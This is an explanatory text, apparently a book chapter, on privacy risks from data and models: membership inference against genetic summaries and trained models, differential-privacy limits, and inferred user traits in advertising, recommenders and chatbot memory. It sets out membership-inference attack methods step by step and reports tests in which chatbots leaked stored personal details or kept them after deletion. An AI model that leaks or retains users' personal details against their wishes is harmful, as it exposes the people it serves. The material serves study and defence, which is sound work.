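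If both of Anna's copies are A, the reference average is 0.40 and the study average is 0.42, then D is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. One position proves nothing, because averages also vary by chance. In a group of 1,000 people, Anna's own genes move each average by less than 0.001. But her contributions all move the averages towards her, while the chance variations mostly cancel out. Homer and colleagues therefore combined all s positions in one statistic:

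T = mean(D) ÷ (SD(D) / √s)

Here SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much D varies between positions. Suppose the mean of D is 2% of SD. With 100 positions, T is 0.2, which is unremarkable. With 50,000 independent positions, T is about 4.5, which would happen by chance about four times in a million.

In simulations, between 10,000 and 50,000 positions were enough to detect someone who made up as little as 0.1% of a group. Homer and colleagues also mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified everyone present, with no false positives. It can also detect a person from a parent's genes, so a relative's data may be enough. The test depends on a well-matched reference population. Without one, Anna may resemble the study group only because she shares its ancestry.

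According to a background note from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (2008), the agency removed the averages from its public databases on 25 August, four days before the paper was published. Researchers would have to apply for access. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) called this a pre-emptive step and acknowledged that few people outside research were then likely to obtain someone's detailed genetic data. The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* reported that the Wellcome Trust in England and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew their averages.

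Ten years later NIH partly reversed the decision. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) explained that NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used such averages to identify a participant, except in research meant to show it was possible. That is some reassurance, because journals had kept publishing averages throughout those ten years and attackers had plenty of opportunity, but it is limited because participants would rarely find out they had been identified. Since May 2019 the averages from most studies have been open again, according to NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019). Institutions can keep them restricted for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions.

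### Membership inference as a game

A trained model is also a summary of many people's records, though a much more complicated one than a table of averages. Researchers define membership inference on a model as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The version in Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, goes as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
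2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they draw a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record. They may query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

Member and non-member records must come from the same population. If all the members were old and all the non-members young, an attacker could tell them apart by age without using the model.

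An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The advantage is zero for guessing and one for a perfect attack.

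### The loss test

Training adjusts a model to do well on its training records, so it usually does slightly better on them than on new ones. The simplest attack uses this difference. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right answer for record x. The loss is

ℓ(x) = −log p

With natural logarithms, a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 60% gives a loss of 0.51. The attacker chooses a cut-off and guesses that every record with a loss below it was in the training data.

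A model that does much better on its training records than on new ones is overfitted. Yeom and colleagues proved that this gap makes membership attacks possible. They also showed that a small gap does not guarantee safety, by building a malicious training procedure whose models predict almost as well as normal ones but reveal exactly who was in the data.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 small pictures, held back another 25,000, and tried the loss test on it. When half of the candidates were members, the test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, as the test predicted.

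The loss test fails on some pictures because they are easy to classify. Any competent network will recognise a clear photograph of a horse, whether or not that photograph was in its training data, and the test counts the resulting low loss as evidence of membership.

### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) describe an attack that infers whether a record was in a target model's training data. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. Because the attacker chose their training sets, they know which records were in each one. They label the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then apply this classifier to the target's outputs.

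The attack needs no access to the target's weights. Shokri and colleagues tested it on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still 90% accurate against Google's when the shadow models were trained entirely on synthetic records. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was more than 70% accurate.

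These are averages, and Carlini and colleagues later found that the attack identifies few members with confidence. On their image classifier, it identified only 0.3% of members when they limited false positives to one in a thousand non-members.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues also used shadow models, but compared each record only with itself. To test Anna's eye scan, the attacker trains many models, half of them with her scan and half without it. For each one, they take the probability p of the right answer and rescale it:

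φ = log(p / (1 − p))

This spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the scan, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to those trained without it. They then query the real model, calculate its φ, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

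N is the formula for the bell curve. A large Λ means the answer is much more typical of models trained on the scan than of models trained without it.

Suppose Anna's scan is unusual. Models trained without it average φ = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, and models trained with it average φ = 3, or about 95%. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The clinic's model gives the right answer for her scan a probability of 95%, so φ is 2.94 and Λ is about 76, which is strong evidence that the clinic trained the model on her scan.

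Suppose another patient has a textbook scan. Models trained without it average 3 and models trained with it average 3.2, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the clinic's model gives the same 95%, Λ is about 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss test would treat the two patients identically.

The new attack did far better at identifying members with confidence, as these figures from Carlini and colleagues show for a false positive rate of 0.1%:

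| Members caught | Loss test | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 categories) | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 categories) | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (sentences from Wikipedia) | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The attack used 256 shadow models per dataset. This was practical for the image datasets because each model took about six minutes to train. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

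### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an insurer has records for 100,000 people and wants to know which of them were among the 1,000 patients whose records were used to train a clinic's model. One attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members as members. Another flags 60% of members but also 40% of non-members.

| | Cautious attack | Loose attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members accused | 50 | 600 |
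| Non-members accused | 99 | 39,600 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 34% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy if half of candidates were members | 52% | 60% |

The loose attack has the better average accuracy, but its flags are almost worthless. A random person on the insurer's list has a 1% chance of being a patient, and a flag from the loose attack raises that only to 1.5%. The cautious attack is barely better than a coin toss on average, but about a third of the people it flags are patients. That isn't proof that any one of them is a patient, but an unscrupulous insurer might well charge all 149 of them more.

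The result also depends on how the attacker chose the candidates. If half the people on the list had been patients, 98% of those the cautious attack flagged would have been patients. A clinic therefore cannot judge the danger to its patients from a published true positive rate without also considering who might attack and what they already know.

### Large language models

The likelihood-ratio attack is hard to run on a large language model because the attacker would have to train many similar models. Most researchers have instead used tests that need less computation and are based on the target model's own loss. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), most tests that are not calibrated for each text are good only at recognising non-members, as the loss test was with pictures.

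Several of these low-compute tests seemed to work well, with AUCs of about 0.8. But many of the researchers had taken their members from before the model's training cut-off and their non-members from after it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, which compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onwards. A reader could tell that an article about a balloon spotted over North America in February 2023 belongs to the second group without consulting any model. When members and non-members come from the same period and sources, the low-compute tests often do barely better than guessing.

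It was unclear whether the low-compute tests were too weak or the models' outputs contained little information about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the full attack to find out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary web text, and used 128 of them as shadow models in each main attack. They split the texts into members and non-members at random, so dates could not be used to tell the two groups apart.

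When each model was trained once through the amount of text usually recommended for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It did not rise steadily with size, and was highest for the model with 85 million weights and lowest for the one with 489 million. Hayes and colleagues could not fully explain this, so their results are a poor basis for predicting how much a model hundreds of times larger would leak.

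Repeating texts in training made the attack more successful. Its AUC was 0.74 against a model trained on half the texts twice, compared with 0.62 against one trained on all of them once. Against another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes through the training data. Longer texts and texts used near the end of training were also easier to detect.

Even with an AUC below 0.7, a few texts could be at high risk, so the attack's most confident guesses matter more than the AUC. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Half of all the candidates were members, so a member was only about two and a half times as likely as a non-member to be among those 1,000. If 1% of the candidates had been members and the error rates had been the same, only about 2% of these guesses would have been right.

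Hayes and colleagues also tried to make the model reproduce the 713 texts. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it. Detecting that a text was in the data is therefore different from recovering it, and a model may pass a test for one but fail a test for the other.

These experiments are somewhat reassuring about a model's initial training on web text, where most documents appear once or a few times among billions. They are much less reassuring about fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a small dataset, often going through the data several times. Researchers have designed attacks specifically for fine-tuned models, including LoRA-Leak for adapters and the method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). A clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot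 on its patients' messages should therefore test that chatbot rather than rely on results for the original model.

Researchers have also begun to build tests around OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public, so they can check what was actually in it. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) is a benchmark that controls for misleading differences between members and non-members, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2.

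### The limit set by differential privacy

Every attack above could be replaced by a better one next year. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases, also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a clinic trains its model with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, every membership attack on it satisfies

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

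This follows from the definition. Training has some chance of producing a model that leads the attacker to conclude that Anna's record was in the data. That chance is the true positive rate if her record was there and the false positive rate if it wasn't. Differential privacy limits how far these two rates can differ. Swapping the two cases gives a similar limit on how rarely the attacker can miss a member. The table below uses whichever limit is stricter and leaves out δ, which should be tiny.

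| False positive rate | Most members any attack can catch, ε = 1 | Most members any attack can catch, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 30% |
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 3.0% |

With ε = 1, the cautious attack on the clinic would be impossible, because it catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of the insurer's candidates were patients, the best possible attack would be right less than 3% of the time when it identified someone as a patient. With ε = 8, it could be right 97% of the time, so the guarantee by itself protects Anna very little.

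A model trained with ε = 8 may still be much safer than its guarantee implies, because the guarantee has to cover an attacker who knows every other record in the data. The added noise and the cap on each record's influence also weaken ordinary attacks. But the evidence for this extra safety comes from experiments, so a clinic that relies on it risks someone finding a better attack.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This related limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.69, since the advantage can never exceed one.

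An attack can also show that a claimed guarantee is false. The likelihood-ratio attack on the CIFAR-10 models caught 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. The natural logarithm of 84 is about 4.4, so the training could not have satisfied differential privacy with any smaller ε and a negligible δ. (Carlini and colleagues had not trained those models with differential privacy.)

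### Proving that a model used someone's data

Authors, artists and newspapers want to use membership inference as evidence against companies that trained on their work without permission. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot provide convincing evidence against a commercial model. To show that the method rarely flags articles that were not in the training data, a newspaper would have to know how the same model would behave if the company had trained it without the newspaper's articles. Only the company could train that version, and doing so would be very expensive.

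The newspaper could test the attack on articles published after the cut-off, but those differ from earlier articles in topic and style as well as membership. Comparing articles from the weeks just before and just after the cut-off reduces these differences. However, the company may have last collected the newspaper's articles a year before the cut-off, in which case neither group was in the data. Companies also sometimes add newer data without changing the official cut-off date.

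A less obvious problem with comparing a published text with unpublished drafts is that publication changes what other people write, and a model may train on their writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne".

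Attacks also frequently misclassify non-members as members when they closely resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. A company accused in court on the basis of such an attack could demonstrate these mistakes to cast doubt on the accusation.

Zhang and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in their data before publishing it. A newspaper could put a random nine-digit number in the hidden code of its web pages. Later it compares how probable the model finds that number with how probable it finds the others. If the model's training had nothing to do with the canary, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank high. For a set X of possible canaries, the chance that the real one is among the top k is therefore

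false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

With a billion possible numbers, ranking in the top ten million gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The owner can calculate this without knowing the company's data or training methods. But the owner has to plant the canary in advance, so it cannot help with articles already in a training set. A company may also strip out hidden text before training, and many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities needed for the comparison.

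The owner could instead watermark the text by using words from a secret list slightly more often than expected by chance. A model trained on enough of this text also uses those words more often. Zhang and colleagues report that this is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but one newspaper supplies far less than 5% of a dataset collected from the whole web.

The third kind of evidence is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt. This needs no advance preparation and is already common in copyright lawsuits. It works only for text the model has memorised well, and experiments by Hayes and colleagues suggest that such text is a small part of its training data.

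The argument against membership inference is convincing when outsiders want to prove something about a closed model, but the attacks can still be useful or harmful. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes outsiders' accusations from a company's tests of its own model before release. The company knows its training set and can hold back a random sample of records for comparison. An insurer could also use the attacks to decide whom to overcharge, because it wouldn't need evidence that would convince a judge.

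### When membership is itself harmful

In every version of the game, the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the data. How much that reveals about a person depends on how the organisation chose its records. If a company trained a language model on most of the public web, an attacker who finds out that Anna's race report was included learns almost nothing about her. But when a clinic has trained a model only on people with diabetes, anyone who can tell that a patient's record was included learns that the patient has diabetes.

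The record an attacker already has may contain the secret. A doctor who has Anna's eye scan might see signs of diabetes in it, so learning that she was in the data would add little except the name of the clinic. An attacker who has only her genetic data or a list of her purchases would learn more, because neither shows whether she is ill. In genetic studies, the attacker also has to find out whether she was a patient or a control, since the controls usually don't have the disease.

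A clinic can reduce the harm from membership inference by training its model on patients from the whole hospital. An attack would work as well as before, but it would reveal only that a person had been to the hospital. The clinic can use this control on source data without knowing which attacks exist, though a mixed dataset may produce a less useful model.

In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), NIH extended its rules on restricted genetic data to generative models trained on that data, classing the models and their weights as derivatives of it. Researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who also have approved access, and may not keep it after their project ends. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025),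 NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for ways to reduce leaks, including those from membership inference.

The pause is stricter than the rules for published averages, which are open unless an institution says a study is sensitive. Some extra caution is reasonable, because a generative model may reproduce individual records as well as reveal who was in the data. But the pause makes no exception for models trained with a small ε, which could be safer than many of the tables NIH already publishes.

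## User profiles and inferred traits

A company can guess whether Anna has diabetes without attacking a clinic's model. It can use records she supplied for other reasons and keep the guess in her user profile. The guess may be a label for advertisers, a list of numbers in a recommender system or a sentence in a chatbot's notes.

### Labels for advertisers

An advertising segment is a list of people or devices that share a label. Some segments come from simple rules. In January 2024 the FTC alleged that InMarket Media, a US data company, had compared phones' location histories with a map of shops, churches and other places, and had sorted the phones' owners into almost 2,000 segments, including "parents of preschoolers" and "Christian church goers".

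Other segments come from classifiers. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the usual method for inferring political affiliation. Developers collect likes, friend counts and other profile data from users who have stated their party. They train a model to predict party from that data, then apply it to users who haven't stated theirs.

The US retailer Target similarly inferred pregnancy from what women bought. A *New York Times* story by Charles Duhigg revealed the practice about a decade before Paul Ohm recalled it in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. According to Duhigg, Target's analysts studied women on its baby-shower registry, whose due dates they knew, and looked for changes in their purchases, such as more unscented lotion or supplements like zinc and magnesium. The analysts then used about 25 products to give every female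 shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Buying lotion does not by itself reveal a pregnancy, and most of these shoppers had never told Target that they were pregnant. The story is good evidence that Target used the method, but not of how often the score was right.

### Vectors for recommender systems

A recommender system can work without labels. In matrix factorisation, a common design, every user and every product has a short vector. To predict how much a user will like a product, the system takes the dot product of their vectors, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths. Training adjusts all the vectors until the predictions fit what people bought or how they rated it.

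Suppose a shop uses two numbers per vector:

- Anna: (0.8, 0.6)
- A blood-glucose meter: (0.9, 0.1)
- A garden hose: (0.1, 0.2)

Anna's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.78 for the meter and 0.20 for the hose. If the first number in a customer's profile is high mainly for people who buy sugar-free sweets and diabetic socks, it works as a rough diabetes score, although nobody at the shop chose or named it.

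Such vectors can predict individual tastes fairly well. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested several systems on Amazon's film and television reviews. For each of 200 users, they mixed one title the user had reviewed with 99 the user had never interacted with. Matrix factorisation trained to rank titles placed the reviewed title at the 81st percentile on average, compared with the 70th for ranking by popularity alone.

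### Notes written by chatbots

Chatbots with a memory feature write down facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their data and donated it. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed requests worded differently. One example entry records that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions.

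OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues classified 7% of memory entries as sensitive under the GDPR and found that 35% of participants had health information in memory. These figures are approximate because a language model did the classifying, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The model also counted only 28% of entries as personal data, which is surely too low legally, since nearly everything in an identifiable person's memory file relates to that person.

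Dash and colleagues found that 84% of chatbot memory entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. Most chatbot memories therefore differ from Target's pregnancy score, which was a guess about something customers had not disclosed. With these memories, the harm comes from keeping what the user said and using it elsewhere.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested Gemini, Google's chatbot, with fictional users who had told it about their lives. Gemini later sent emails for them, and in 31.9% of its tests it leaked a stored detail that the conversation had not mentioned. The leaked details included a miscarriage and a family's reaction to someone coming out as gay.

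### Guessing traits from ordinary text

Language models can also infer what a user has not said. *SPARC* (2026) summarises the study that drew attention to this, in which Staab and colleagues asked models to guess eight attributes of the people behind 520 real Reddit profiles. In one example, retold in Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, GPT-4 guessed where someone lived from a complaint about an intersection on their commute. The complaint mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

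In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete private ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B removed messages in which people described themselves directly, such as "Being a 22-year-old student", and then guessed the three traits from the remaining messages.

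The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect score. For each group, precision P is the share of people the model places in the group who belong there, and recall R is the share of the group's members the model places there. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and the weighted score is the average F1 across groups, weighted by group size.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Language model |
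|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, though most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese. Zaman and Garimella also leave unclear how thoroughly they removed place names. In their introduction they describe software that deletes the names, but in their methods section they describe using it only to audit the messages. If a message complaining about traffic in Lagos kept the city's name, the model could identify the country with almost no inference.

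The gender result looks weaker when measured by accuracy. The model was right about 76% of the time, but guessing "man" for everyone would have been right 66% of the time. The model barely beat the conventional classifier on age.

Zaman and Garimella also tried to infer religion for 212 of the Indian participants. The model scored 0.83 from YouTube searches and 0.71 from ChatGPT histories. For comparison, guessing "Hindu" every time would score about 0.71 in a group that matched India's population, which is about four-fifths Hindu.

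Text about mental health seems to reveal more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details, and one of its first three guesses was right for 94.3%. The second figure is inflated because some questions have only a few possible answers. When the model guessed how often someone got emotional support, its first guess was right 39.6% of the time, and one of its first three was right 81.1% of the time.

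An observer may be able to infer a writer's traits without seeing the text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports estimating writers' ages from a model's internal state alone, with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for a simple baseline.

People are poor at judging which traits a language model can infer from a text. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read short texts and picked the traits they thought a model could infer. Only 8% identified every inferable trait, and 14% missed all of them. Participants also often overestimated what models could infer. This weakens the argument that users accept these inferences when they agree to share their messages.

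### When the guess is wrong

The errors in Zaman and Garimella's study mainly affected people who did not fit a stereotype. Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions. It identified only 53% of Pakistani users correctly, and often inferred from fluent English or technical skill that someone lived in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An advertiser who relied on these labels could show a software job to men and leave out many qualified women.

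A model may also report high confidence in a wrong guess. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its author, who was 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, but three other models did no better than chance while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, the best model came close to the teenager's age only a third of the time. Lee chose the texts to mislead, so the test does not measure how often models misjudge ordinary writing.

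ChatGPT already estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and acts on the result, using a system OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate draws on signals such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they log in. It can override the birth date the user gave. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

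TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults resented having to give more personal details to correct a wrong guess about their age. The harm also depends heavily on how the guess is used. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode loses some features and sees no advertisements, but a company that used the same prediction to sell diet pills to teenagers could do serious harm when the prediction was right.

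### The law on inferences

European law gives people fewer rights over conclusions drawn about them than over the data behind those conclusions. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data, arguing that people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them, partly because companies can invoke trade secrets. By then, the EU's Court of Justice had mostly limited data protection law to the data going into a decision. In its 2017 *Nowak* ruling, for example, it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, but that the candidate cannot use the right of correction to fix wrong answers afterwards.

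Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable result. The photo service would struggle to justify Anna's diabetes label, since many people run for a charity because of a relative. But it could still store her picture, so the right would restrict the derived trait but not the source data.

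In 2022 the Court of Justice held in Case C-184/20 that publishing data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only likely that the buyer is the patient. It is still uncertain how weak a statistical connection can be before the rule stops applying.

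California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose these inferences on request, including ones it generated itself, though it need not reveal trade secrets about how it made them. The law's right of deletion is narrower and covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Anna could therefore find out about the diabetes label, but the company could argue that it doesn't have to delete the label.

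The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC has dealt with sensitive segments case by case, through orders that bind only the companies they name. Its 2024 settlement with InMarket barred the company from selling products that categorise or target people by their visits to sensitive places. Later that year, the FTC made similar allegations against Gravy Analytics, accusing it of selling traits such as religious views inferred from phone locations.

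### Solove's case against sensitive categories

Solove considers special protection for sensitive data a dead end. Lists of sensitive data typically include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but Solove finds no coherent theory behind them, and many of the categories have unclear boundaries. A company can also avoid a restricted category by using a substitute, as a shop does when it targets buyers of sugar-free food instead of people with diabetes.

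Lawmakers and judges can close that gap by protecting any data that supports a sensitive inference, as C-184/20 does. But with enough data and computing power, most ordinary records support one. Anna's groceries may suggest something about her health, and her Sunday journeys may suggest her religion. Nearly all personal data then counts as sensitive, and most organisations break the law every day. The category no longer separates dangerous processing from harmless processing, but narrowing it would make it easy to evade.

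Solove therefore concludes that privacy law should protect data in proportion to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or transferring it. He argues that nobody can tell how much protection data needs from the data alone, because the danger lies in what someone does with it. On this view, a regulator should be much more concerned about an insurer's use of Anna's grocery list than about a shop's use of it to restock shelves.

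Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that such arguments concede too much to AI companies. They call it "privacy nihilism" to abandon data categories because AI can supposedly infer everything from everything. They argue that many impressive results come from "conceptual overfitting", in which developers fit a complicated trait to whatever data is easy to get. They compare this to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. A model that predicts "political orientation" from friend counts may have learned only what distinguishes people who announce their party online. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that tens of thousands of biologists had contributed, and decades of theory connected its data to what it predicted.

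The recent measurements partly support them. A model that fails to identify anyone over 45 can't infer every trait from any data. But Solove's argument only requires that much ordinary data supports some sensitive inference, and the results for country and mental health make that plausible. Weak inferences can still be dangerous, since an insurer can overcharge Anna because of a mistaken diabetes label. A law based on harm would cover that case without anyone having to decide whether the label was health data.

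The two sides also agree that the law should not rely on categories of data alone, so their views are closer than the word "nihilism" suggests. Engelmann and Nissenbaum favour contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by its type, by who sends and receives it, and by its purpose. The two sides disagree mainly over whether the type of data should remain one of the tests.

When a data broker assigns a woman a diabetes score, nothing bad has happened to her yet. The harm may come a year later at another company, and she may see only a higher price with no explanation. To prevent that harm, a regulator would have to predict what every buyer might do with the score. Ohm adds in Jotwell that harmful inference is hard to separate from legitimate inquiry. For example, a hospital could use the same score to find people with untreated diabetes.

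Lists of banned categories are crude, but a regulator can check for violations before anyone is harmed. An inspector can find a segment called "Christian church goers" in a data broker's catalogue and order the broker to stop selling it, even if the segment is accurate. Such lists work best for labels that companies write down and sell, and do little about a recommender system's vectors, which have no labels to check.

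### Access, correction and deletion for a vector

If Anna asks the shop for her profile, it can send her the numbers 0.8 and 0.6, but she can't learn anything from them. A useful answer would list what the system does with them, such as the products it ranks highest for her and any segments it has put her in. To find out whether the vector indicates diabetes, the shop would have to train a classifier on customers known to have the disease and run it on her vector. That would create a health label that didn't exist before, so it is a poor way to answer an access request.

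Correcting the vector is no easier, because no single number in it is wrong in the way a misspelt name is. One proposal replaces the vector with a short plain-language description that the user can read and edit. Mamie and van den Bergh tested an existing system of this kind. When they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, the predicted ratings rose slightly for films of every genre. Crime films moved up only about four places out of 330 on average, which could have been chance.

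The system was trained to predict star ratings, and it used the profile mostly to estimate how generously the person rated things. Mamie and van den Bergh blame this training goal rather than written profiles in general, and a system trained to rank films might respond better to edits. A right to edit a profile is of little use unless the edits change the recommendations, which a regulator can test by making an edit and comparing the results.

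The notes chatbots keep about users are readable, but users may not be able to see or delete all of them. Jarin and colleagues posed as two fictional people in conversations with five chatbots, then compared each service's visible memory with its answers to direct questions. On average, the answers revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 personal attributes than the memory page did. After the researchers deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed attributes in 26.7% of direct tests and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. The fictional people had unusual details, so lucky guesses probably don't explain most of these results. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used only two fictional people, but the differences between services suggest that much better deletion is possible.

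If the shop deletes Anna's whole vector but keeps her purchase history, it can recreate the vector, as with a face template. Removing only the diabetes signal is harder. If the shop deletes her purchases of sugar-free sweets and recalculates, it gets (0.7, 0.6). The glucose meter still scores 0.69 and the hose 0.19, because her other purchases resemble those of customers with diabetes. Her purchases also helped train the products' vectors, which raises the separate problem of what to delete from a trained model.

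The shop could instead leave the vector unchanged and never recommend diabetes products to Anna or share her score. This protects her even if the vector still carries the signal. But to block those recommendations, the shop has to store a note that Anna does not want to see diabetes products, and anyone who reads that note may draw the same conclusion about her health.

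## What language models represent about the people they talk to

A recommender system's vector can work as a diabetes score without anyone designing it to. A language model's activations may similarly represent a user's traits, even if the chatbot keeps no notes on its users. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot for a half-marathon training plan and mentions insulin but not her age, job or income. The model computes thousands of activations for each token she types, and some may encode a guess about who she is. If so, someone with access to the model's internals could read that guess, and it could change the plan she gets.

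### Reading a trait and changing it

The simplest probe for a trait takes a weighted sum of activations and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

Here x is the list of activations at one token, θ is a list of coefficients that the researcher fits on labelled conversations, and x·θ is their dot product. As a simplified example, a probe for "over 64" might use three activations instead of thousands. If θ is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and Anna's activations are (1, 2, 1), the dot product is 2 and the probe gives an 88% probability that Anna is over 64.

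To test whether the model also uses the trait, researchers change the activations and compare the answers, a method called steering:

x′ = x + N·v

The direction v is often the probe's coefficients, θ, and N sets the strength. With v = θ and N = −5, Anna's activations become (1, −1, −3) and the probe's estimate drops to 5%. If the model now suggests a tougher training plan, the direction affects its answers.

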